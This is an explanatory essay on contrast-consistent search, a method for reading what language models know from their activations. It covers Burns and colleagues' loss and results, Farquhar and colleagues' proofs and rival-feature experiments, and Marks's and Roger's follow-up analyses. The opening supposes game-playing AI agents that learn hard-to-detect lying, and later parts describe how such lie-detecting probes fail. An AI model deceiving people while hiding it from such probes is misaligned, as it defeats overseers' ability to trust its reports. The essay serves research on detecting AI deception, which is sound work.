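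Burns and colleagues rely on a logical property of truth. If a question has a clear answer, "yes" and "no" cannot both be right, so their probabilities should sum to one. Most features of a text lack this property. Adding "Yes" or "No" to a question about cats doesn't change its topic, so a feature for the topic has the same value in both texts, whereas a feature for truth has opposite values. If few other features in a language model reverse in this way, a search for features that do should find truth, or at worst a short list that includes it.

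Such a search also uses no answers, so it treats questions that experts cannot settle the same way as easy ones, and mistakes in human labels cannot affect it. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. Such agents might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect while still representing internally that they are lying. A probe on their activations might then provide useful evidence even though their output would not.

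### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS takes a set of yes-no questions and a language model whose weights it leaves unchanged. It writes each question qᵢ once with each answer to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (xᵢ⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (xᵢ⁻). CCS runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each, φ(xᵢ⁺) and φ(xᵢ⁻).

The two texts differ in their final word and also in their truth. To stop the probe from learning the final word, CCS subtracts the average activation of each half of the data:

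φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the mean over all the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but say that this isn't essential.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for the final word (+1 for "Yes", −1 for "No") and one for truth (+1 for true, −1 for false). The texts would lie at the corners of a square, as the coloured shapes did.

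| Text | Before normalisation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (1, 0) and the "No" texts average (−1, 0). Subtracting each group's mean from its texts sets the first number to zero everywhere and leaves the second number, which represents truth, unchanged.

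Next, a linear probe turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probe's outputs on the two halves of a pair. The loss is the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 minimizes it. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is 0, and it is 0.25 for that probe. A probe that always outputs 0 minimizes the confidence loss but has a consistency loss of 1.

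After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes". They may differ slightly, so CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

It predicts "yes" if p̃ is above 0.5.

A probe that outputs 1 for every true text and 0 for every false one has zero loss, but so does a probe with these outputs reversed. The loss therefore does not determine which group of answers is correct. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide, by scoring both possibilities on the test set and keeping the higher accuracy. This slightly raises the average score for random guessing, to about 52% on 400 test questions. They also describe how conjunctions could, in principle, identify the correct group without labels. Joining one statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in must be the false one.

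### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering review sentiment, article topics, story endings, common sense and other tasks. They drew 1,000 examples from most datasets, using 60% of the examples for training and the rest for testing, and used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

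For comparison, they asked the models for answers directly, without giving examples (zero-shot prompting). Models often favour one answer word over the other, so the team calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving the threshold until the model's answers were split evenly between the two words. They also trained a logistic regression on the same activations with labels, as a ceiling. The table gives average accuracy (%). Like the team's averages, it excludes the sixth model, T0, because T0 had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

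| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| PCA on differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4 points on average, but by just under 2 points when T5 is excluded. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. It was still 12.5 points below the ceiling, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS did not extract.

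Accuracy well above chance without any labels was still striking, and Burns and colleagues gave three further reasons to think the probes had found something like truth. One was that probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, including tasks with different answer words. For example, probes trained only on the sentiment of Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets. This makes it unlikely that they had merely learned which answer word was more common in one dataset.

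The second reason comes from a test with misleading prompts, in which the team put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS figures come from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question. On the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. A series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prefix may have made the output less accurate because it was unusual, not because the model was imitating false answers. The team did not test any model that was actively lying.

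Burns and colleagues' third reason was that truth seemed easy to find. Instead of using CCS, they took the difference φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻) for each question, ran PCA on these differences, and classified questions by the sign of the first component. This scored 70.1%, only about a point below CCS, which they read as a sign that truth is a salient feature. But PCA has no consistency or confidence loss, so its success also suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Taking the difference within a pair cancels whatever the two texts have in common.

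### A zero-loss probe for every yes/no feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself gives no preference to truth. Their first theorem concerns any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be the correct answer, but it might equally be whether the question begins with "Is". Define a probe by

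p(xᵢ⁺) = h(qᵢ) and p(xᵢ⁻) = 1 − h(qᵢ).

This probe has zero loss, the lowest possible, and its prediction for each question is h(qᵢ). Substituting its outputs into the formulas proves both claims. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

Four questions show how little the loss can distinguish.

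| Question | Truth: p⁺, p⁻ | Begins with "Is": p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Are snakes mammals? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The second probe answers "yes" to both sums and "no" to both questions about animals, so it is right half the time. It is still perfectly confident, and it is perfectly consistent because it never labels both answers to a question as true.

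Negation therefore constrains the two halves of one pair but not how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another. The loss averages one term per question, and each term is zero whether the answer is "yes" or "no". With 600 training questions, all 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰) have zero loss, and each additional question doubles that number.

A real probe never reaches exactly zero loss, because σ gives only values strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem addresses whether the loss might still favour truth among the imperfect probes that training produces.

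### Turning one probe into another

A probe p gives each question q an answer f(q), which is 0 or 1. For any such probe and any other assignment g of 0 or 1 to the questions, Farquhar and colleagues build a new probe p′ that answers according to g and has the same loss as p. They keep both of p's outputs on questions where f and g agree, and replace each output x with 1 − x on questions where f and g differ.

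The paper writes this rule with a continuous version of the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true:

a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a.

The operation a ⊕ b gives a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1. The new probe is p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where the bracket is 1 exactly when f(q) and g(q) differ.

Replacing each of a probe's outputs p with 1 − p can change the loss that Burns and colleagues proposed. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for the "Yes" text and 0.2 for the "No" text. Its consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and its confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. After the replacement, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the confidence loss falls to 0.1² = 0.01, so the total is 0.02.

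The cause is a bias in the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For example, a probe that outputs the same number k for every text has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, though nothing about the task favours 0.4 over 0.6. In the appendix of their paper, Farquhar and colleagues remove the bias by using

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

as the confidence loss. The best constant outputs are then 0.4 and 0.6.

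Flipping both outputs leaves this symmetrised loss unchanged but reverses the answer. The consistency loss equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and flipping only changes the sign of the expression in brackets, so its square stays the same. Flipping also only reorders the four numbers in the confidence loss, so their minimum does not change. The answer reverses because the averaged prediction goes from p̃ to 1 − p̃. In the worked case, the prediction goes from 0.85 to 0.15 and the symmetrised loss is 0.02 both times.

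The construction requires the symmetrised loss, but the conclusion also holds for the original loss. Exchanging the two outputs, instead of subtracting each from 1, also reverses the answer and leaves both losses unchanged.

| Outputs p⁺, p⁻ | Prediction p̃ | Original loss | Symmetrised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1, 0.8 (flipped) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 0.9 (exchanged) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

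The published proof does not account for a probe that gives both halves of a pair the same output, as a constant probe does. In that case p̃ is exactly 0.5, and flipping leaves it at 0.5, so the answer does not change. This hardly matters in practice, because a trained probe will almost never give two different texts exactly the same output.

The proof resembles the shuffling argument of Saunshi and colleagues, and Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement. But the consistency loss constrains what is learned even less than the contrastive loss does, because it never compares one question with another.

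### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems allow a probe to be any function of the text. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems do not show that a linear probe on a language model's activations can express the rivals, or that training would find them. Burns and colleagues also made their claim about features that a language model contains, and most of the 2⁶⁰⁰ sets of answers correspond to no such feature. The theorems therefore show that a low CCS loss is not in itself a reason to think a probe has found truth, but truth could still be the only consistent feature that a linear probe can easily find.

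Normalisation does rule out one rival, a linear probe that answers "yes" to every question with outputs near 1 on the "Yes" texts and near 0 on the "No" texts. Such a probe would need a positive score θ·φ̃(x) + b on every "Yes" text and a negative score on every "No" text. But the normalised activations average zero within each set, so the average score is b for both.

Few other rivals can be excluded in this way when the training set is small. With one prompt, 600 questions make 1,200 texts, while an activation in the model Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers. Unless the activations have linear relations beyond those that normalisation creates, a linear probe can produce any scores that average b on each half. It can therefore fit any set of answers with at least one "yes" and one "no", and scaling up its weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Burns and colleagues usually trained on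 all their prompts together, which gives about 10,800 texts, so this argument does not cover every set of answers in their main experiments.

A probe that had learned arbitrary answers to the training questions would be useless on new ones. CCS probes often did well on new questions and datasets, so they must have found something systematic. The consistency loss cannot explain this, since arbitrary answers would have satisfied it just as well. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes worked even when trained on a single contrast pair, though results varied greatly between datasets. Many directions separate two points, so the loss on one pair cannot identify truth. Success in that case must come from an inductive bias, which may favor truth because the two activations differ mostly in that direction.

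In their post, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS depends empirically on inductive biases and does not follow from the loss. They think the method's supporters bear the burden of proof, since nobody has shown why linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things. Burns has replied that the candidates are few enough to check. Whether they are depends on how many other consistent features a model encodes in a form that a linear probe can read.

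### How a rival feature can survive normalisation

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both halves of each contrast pair, and some CCS probes learned to sort the questions by this word. Sam Marks, commenting on the post, did not see how this was possible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output. The averaged prediction is then always 0.5, and the symmetrised loss cannot fall below 0.2, which it reaches when both outputs are 0.4 or both are 0.6.

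Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had instead learned the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer word.

| Answer word | Added word | Detects "Banana" | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Banana | 1 | 1 |
| No | Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Shed | 0 | 0 |
| No | Shed | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the two outputs in each pair are opposite, so the loss is zero. The averaged prediction is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". This column shows the probe from the first theorem, with h as the added word.

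Normalisation also fails to remove the exclusive-or. If each feature is coded as +1 or −1, the exclusive-or is, up to its sign, the product of the two codes. Half of the "Yes" texts end in "Banana", so half have a product of +1 and half −1, and their mean is zero. The same is true of the "No" texts, so subtracting the means does not change the exclusive-or. Truth is also an exclusive-or that involves the answer word, because a text is true when its answer word matches the correct answer. Shah pointed out that it was therefore unclear how further normalisation could remove the "Banana" exclusive-or without also removing truth, the feature that CCS is meant to find.

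A remaining difficulty is that a linear probe can read the exclusive-or only if the model encodes it in a direction of its own, because the exclusive-or groups opposite corners of a square together. There are good reasons for a model to encode truth this way, but it is less obvious why a model would compute whether exactly one of "No" and "Banana" appears.

Shah suggested that such combinations are useful for later computation. A threshold on a weighted sum of two binary features can implement 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for them. The exceptions are the exclusive-or and its opposite, which a threshold can also implement if the exclusive-or has its own direction. He thought the pattern especially plausible when a "Yes" or "No" follows a statement, since whether the answer is correct depends on both the statement and the answer. He said that the team had seen the pattern in PCA plots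 outside the paper, but he could not remember whether they came from this experiment or another. He called the idea that the pattern occurs more widely speculation.

### Do language models encode arbitrary combinations?

Marks found the general claim so implausible that he set out to refute it. He reasoned that it would make linear probes fail whenever conditions changed. Suppose a model encodes features a and b, coded as ±1, and their product ab, all equally strongly and in separate directions. A researcher trains a probe to detect a on data where b is always −1. In this data ab equals −a, so the probe learns to use the difference a − ab. If b then becomes +1, ab equals a, so the difference is zero and the probe can only guess, but real probes often do better.

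He reported his tests in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, and the results contradicted his view. The inputs were true and false statements about the locations of cities, some containing "not", with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. He trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a combination with no obvious use. In every case he tried, including one with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", the probes detected such combinations perfectly or almost perfectly.

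One of his variations closely resembles the normalisation in CCS. He grouped the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's mean from the statements in it. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice", and of "not" and truth.

Marks also tested whether such directions arise by chance because activations have so many dimensions. He shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned. Linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they reached no more than 75% accuracy on the exclusive-or, the most that a linear classifier can get from the two features alone. Training therefore seems to make the exclusive-or detectable by a linear probe.

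He had only 1,500 statements of each kind, with activations of 5,120 numbers each. Some probes scored below 50%, which he attributed to how he had split this small dataset into training and test statements. He reran the experiments on 10,000 inputs of a different form to check that such scores disappeared. Replications had mixed results. One commenter, using a different model and Amazon reviews, detected the sentiment and the name with over 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%, a result the commenter called preliminary. Others found that Pythia 70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training.

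Marks and the commenters proposed two kinds of explanation. The model may compute many combinations because some of them are useful, or the combinations may be a by-product of other computations. For instance, a model may encode "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and a probe can detect the difference if it is systematic. Marks gave the most weight to another by-product explanation, in which a probe adds up faint signals from many features that each correlate with some combination of the original two, but he remained confused about the result.

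He and Shah agreed that simple features are probably more salient than their combinations. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, and their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards. This would help explain why ordinary probes still work under new conditions. If the direction for ab is half as strong as the direction for a, the probe trained above gives a weight of 1 to a and −½ to ab. Its output in training is a(1 + ¼). When b changes, the output becomes a(1 − ¼), so the probe is less confident but still right. Marks's probes fit this only partly. A probe for truth trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

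If the wider claim is true without limit, a model with N features would also encode every exclusive-or of two or more of them, for a total of 2ᴺ − 1 directions. Shah guessed that models encode combinations of two features but not most larger ones.

CCS can fail even if the number of rivals to truth is much smaller. The relevant rivals combine a feature of the questions with the answer word, and each feature gives at most one such combination, so a model with a thousand of these features would give CCS up to a thousand candidates. Normalisation removes the answer word itself. Without that step, Shah expected CCS to learn the answer word in nearly all of the team's experiments. The consistency loss does not favour truth over a random word among the remaining combinations, so the outcome depends on how strongly the activations encode each one.

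## Tests of which feature the knowledge probes find

Many combinations of a question's features with the answer word can satisfy the consistency loss, so the one a probe finds should depend on how strongly the activations encode each combination. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding rival features to prompts and recording whether probes identified the rival feature or the correct answer. Other researchers examined whether the consistency loss contributes to CCS's accuracy. These studies used language models from 2023 or earlier, so the findings may not hold for current ones.

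### Three models and five methods

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models, T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and Chinchilla-70B. Burns and colleagues had also tested T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Chinchilla-70B, published in 2022, has 70 billion parameters. The team read activations from the encoder output of the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

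The questions came mainly from three datasets: IMDb (whether a film review is positive or negative), BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (which of two topics a text is about). On each dataset, the team compared CCS, PCA and k-means, all of which are unsupervised. CCS used the symmetrised loss. PCA and k-means used the differences between the two normalised activations in each pair, and k-means divided these differences into two clusters.

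The team used an untrained CCS probe with random weights as a floor and logistic regression trained with labels as a ceiling. They scored the logistic regression on its training data, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on new questions. Like Burns and colleagues, the team used labels to decide which of a method's two groups meant "yes".

Farquhar and colleagues ran every method with 50 seeds. For CCS, the seed determines only the probe's starting weights. They reported all 50 runs, rather than keeping only the lowest-loss run out of ten as Burns and colleagues had, so readers can see how often training reaches each solution.

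### A random word at the end of the prompt

The default IMDb prompts come in pairs that show the same review, with one ending in "the sentiment of this example is positive" and the other in "the sentiment of this example is negative". The modified prompts add "Banana" after a random half of the questions and "Shed" after the rest, using the same word for both prompts in a pair. Since the word is unrelated to the review, a probe that detects which word was added will be right about the sentiment only half the time.

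On Chinchilla, the three unsupervised methods, CCS, PCA and k-means, classified sentiment well with the default prompt. With the added word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the questions by the added word with high accuracy. CCS results varied by seed, and in a substantial number of runs the probe identified the word perfectly. All CCS runs used the same data, loss and optimiser, so the variation must have come from the starting weights.

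PCA, like CCS, can find the added word because normalisation does not remove the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer word. This combination could arise because the activations come from the last token, which is now part of the added word. Suppose that the activations for "positive" and "negative" differ by 10 units when "Banana" follows but only 6 units when "Shed" follows. Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 8, leaving the "Banana" pairs at +2 and the "Shed" pairs at −2. If the correct answer shifts the differences by only ±1 in another direction, the added word has a variance of 4 and the correct answer a variance of 1, so PCA returns the added word. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a small change in how strongly a model encodes the answer word would be enough for PCA to find the added word instead of the correct answer.

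The results varied across models and datasets.

| Model | IMDb | BoolQ | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | PCA and k-means find the word; CCS varies by seed | Roughly the same, but accuracy is not high even with the default prompt | PCA and k-means find the topic; CCS finds the topic or the word |
| T5-11B | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracies | Similar to Chinchilla, with lower accuracies | All unsupervised methods near chance |
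| T5-FLAN-XXL | More resistant | More resistant | More resistant |

CCS in particular still found the word in T5-FLAN-XXL with some seeds. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that training the model to follow instructions made its activations more robust.

Chinchilla's DBpedia result fits the idea that these methods find the most salient feature. The correct choice lay along the first principal component and the added word along the second, and PCA and k-means did well on the correct choice. PCA finds the most salient feature almost by definition. The CCS result is more informative because CCS does not explicitly maximise variance, yet its probes found one or the other of the same two features. On T5-11B, logistic regression could solve the DBpedia task but the unsupervised methods could not. The team thinks the activations contained the answer in linear form, but not prominently enough for the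 unsupervised methods to find it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything as drastic as "Banana" and "Shed", but they argue in their post that it may contain subtler patterns that nobody notices, such as some questions beginning with "What" and the others with "Why". The experiment does not measure how often that happens.

### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment uses a more realistic competing feature, somebody's opinion. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews and says that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A randomly chosen sentence, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", follows the review. The prompt ends with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

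On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time CCS did so consistently across seeds. A plot of the first three principal components showed two large groups, one for each opinion, with smaller groups for sentiment inside them. The activations therefore still encoded the sentiment, but less prominently than the opinion.

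The team also varied the strength of the rival feature by stating Alice's opinion between zero and seven times. For Chinchilla and T5-11B, stating it once was enough for the methods to predict it. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more repetitions, and CCS's results still varied by seed with the five repetitions used in the main comparison. The methods predicted Alice's opinion at every layer of Chinchilla that the team tried.

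Farquhar and colleagues point out that two explanations fit their results equally well. The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes, or they may detect only whether two words in the prompt are the same.

| Alice's word | Answer word | Same word? |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 |
| positive | negative | 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 |
| negative | negative | 1 |

Only one text in each pair has matching words, so a probe that detects a match has zero loss. Its averaged prediction is "positive" exactly when Alice's word is "positive", even if the probe does not represent Alice or her beliefs. One could test whether the probe only detects matching words by having Alice express her view in other words, such as "Alice loved it".

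Another possible explanation, based on the preamble, is that the probe detects whether the last word was the expected one. If everyone copies Alice, a model trained to predict text should expect the speaker to give her answer too. One commenter on the post argues that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to imitate human text, contains nothing except simulations of people, so it has no separate knowledge of its own to find. Farquhar and colleagues define a model's knowledge more modestly, as whatever in its weights makes its predictions consistently successful. On all of these readings, someone who wanted the review's sentiment would have got something else from the probe.

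### An opinion that Alice never states

The third experiment, which uses neither random words nor stated opinions, draws on DBpedia texts, half about companies and half about one of thirteen other topics. The prompt contains three examples in which Alice chooses between two topics, then a new text followed by "Alice says" and one of the two choices. In the default version, Alice answers all three examples correctly. In the modified version, she is right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt includes an explanation that she avoids saying "company" because she dislikes capitalism.

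All questions share the same introduction, so no added word distinguishes them. To predict Alice's answer to the new text, a probe has to give the correct choice for other topics and the wrong one for companies. The team used only the labels from the other topics to decide which group meant which answer. Using the company labels too might have led them to reverse the predictions of a probe that was wrong about companies, which would have hidden the effect.

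On Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's answer for texts about companies, and the rest gave the correct topic. CCS did relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic even for companies. But Chinchilla's activations formed four clusters when plotted, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company, so a method could also have grouped the texts by Alice's answer.

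The other two models did not show the effect. Accuracy on T5-FLAN-XXL was high with both prompts. The team thought it was more or less luck that the model's most prominent direction represented the correct choice rather than whether the topic was a company. On T5-11B, CCS scored much higher on companies than on other topics, where it scored about 60%, with either prompt. The team thought the probe had mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else.

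A probe that gives Alice's answer may not be making a mistake. The text ends by reporting what Alice says, and in the modified prompt she would say the wrong topic, so the probe might be tracking whether that report is true. The designers wanted the probe to find the topic of the text, but the consistency loss does not distinguish between these two targets.

A researcher without labels would have had some warning in two of the three experiments on Chinchilla.

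| Rival | PCA and k-means find | CCS finds | Visible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word, IMDb | The word | Varies by seed | Seeds disagree |
| Stated opinion, IMDb | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion | None |
| Implied opinion, DBpedia | The topic | Alice's answer in almost half of runs | Seeds and methods disagree |

In the last case, repeating the training would very likely expose the problem. If each run has an even chance of either outcome, ten runs will all agree only about one time in 500. But in the second case, 50 runs and three methods all gave the same wrong answer.

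### A search for other people's beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the features hardest to distinguish from a model's own knowledge will be its representations of other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. These beliefs are also consistent under negation, so more consistency conditions might not separate them from what the model itself knows.

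According to their post, the team wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping for direct evidence that CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. The team said that their hypothesis may have been wrong, that Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, or that their code may have contained a bug. They thought it likely that the search had not found robust directions, and they knew that some probes had failed to generalize from the training statements to the statements used to interpret the probes.

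Most of the team still thought the hypothesis was about 90–95% likely to be correct, and one member put it at 75%. Those figures rest mainly on the conceptual argument, since the experiment did not support the hypothesis. In more recent work on a related problem, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing lie-detection probes and found that many fail when a model plays a character whose beliefs contradict reality.

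### Three wordings of the same question

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did not plant a rival feature. They attached a true or a false answer to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which language models tend to repeat common misconceptions, and compared three prompts. The default prompt asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt first instructs the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presents the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith. TruthfulQA's creators had already used this wording to improve models' own answers.

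On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with the literal or professor prompts, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. Since the literal prompt also helped, the improvement did not depend on mentioning a professor. The differences were less systematic for the T5 models. Most results for T5-11B were at chance, while k-means on T5-FLAN-XXL was clearly more accurate with the professor prompt.

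Instructions can change what a model computes, and they may lead it to represent the literal truth of an answer more clearly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the wording should not matter if a method detects what a model knows. Choosing a wording is still a practical problem, because the team could tell that the default prompt was worse only by comparing the results with the correct answers. Someone studying questions without known answers could not do this. Training on several wordings at once, as Burns and colleagues had done, did not help much.

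Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reports a similar sensitivity in GPT-J, one of the models that Burns and colleagues studied. When he added "That's right!" to the end of the text, CCS became much less accurate on the last layer, but logistic regression stayed about as accurate as before. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier. He speculates that GPT-J discards some information about truth near its last layer when that information does not help predict the next token. Such additions did not affect UnifiedQA, which specialises in answering questions.

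### How much the consistency loss contributes

In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate. In every case the team examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. The team took this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect, since PCA does not use the CCS loss.

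Two methods can agree more often than independence predicts because some questions are harder than others for almost any method. Suppose two methods always answer the easy half of the questions correctly and are right 60% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors there. Each is 80% accurate overall, so independence across all questions would predict 68% agreement, but they agree on 76%. Agreement above 68% therefore does not establish that two methods rely on the same feature.

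Accuracy gives more direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Scott Emmons reports that PCA on the differences is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. These percentages are ratios of accuracies, so they make the gap look smaller than it is. Mean accuracy was 69.2% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS, so PCA achieves about 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing at 50%. The consistency loss can therefore still explain only a little of that improvement. On Chinchilla with default prompts, k-means was about as accurate as CCS, often with a higher average, and its accuracy always varied much less between seeds.

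Algebra explains part of this similarity. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that a direction gives to the two normalised halves of a pair. Both average zero over the data, so the variance of their difference is

average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 · average of s⁺s⁻.

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Scores of 3 and −3 contribute 36, while scores of 3 and 3 contribute nothing. PCA on the differences therefore favors consistent directions, even though its objective has no explicit consistency term. Consistency still plays a part, but the contrast pairs already supply most of the preference for it.

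The form of the loss also seems to matter little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) introduces a different loss, one setting of which produced probe weights very similar to those of CCS. Another setting appeared somewhat more accurate, though Fry et al. call this result tentative. Farquhar and colleagues note that the outputs of these more accurate probes clustered around 0.5, so they are harder to interpret as confident probabilities of truth.

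### Twenty accurate probes

Roger asked how special the direction found by CCS is. He studied UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten seeds, using only datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy, partly because the method uses labels to choose the better of a probe's two interpretations. A co-author of the CCS paper replied that the improvement over this baseline was still large, since going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five.

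Other results supported CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets was almost as accurate as separate probes for each, so it had found something that the datasets share. When CCS was accurate, it also found similar directions from different seeds. Roger considers even a cosine similarity of 0.4 high, because UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

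He then trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For probes trained on all datasets with UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Roger concluded that the model has many truth-like features and that picking out the one that represents its beliefs might be difficult.

Twenty perpendicular probes need not detect twenty different features. In the discussion, Roger gives an example in which every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then gives a perfect probe perpendicular to all the others, but the probes agree on every text. The CCS author made the same objection and asked whether the probes gave meaningfully different answers. One can test this by looking for questions on which they disagree, especially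 questions unlike those in the training data.

Roger also removed the direction that joins the average true text to the average false text. Afterwards, neither CCS nor logistic regression did better than chance. The CCS author took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But removing this direction gives the true and false texts the same average in every remaining direction, which usually leaves a linear classifier little to use. This would happen even if the texts differed in several separate features that all correlated with truth, so the result does not show how many such features there are.

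His measurements of the loss on new questions are more direct evidence of what the probes learn. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.2 under the original formula, and the trained probes sometimes did worse than this on test questions. They often judged both answers to a question true, or both false, with high confidence. Their predictions could still be correct, even without the consistency that was supposed to identify truth. For example, outputs of 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No" give a loss of 0.91, but the method averages 0.95 and 1 − 0.7 to get 0.625, so it answers "yes".

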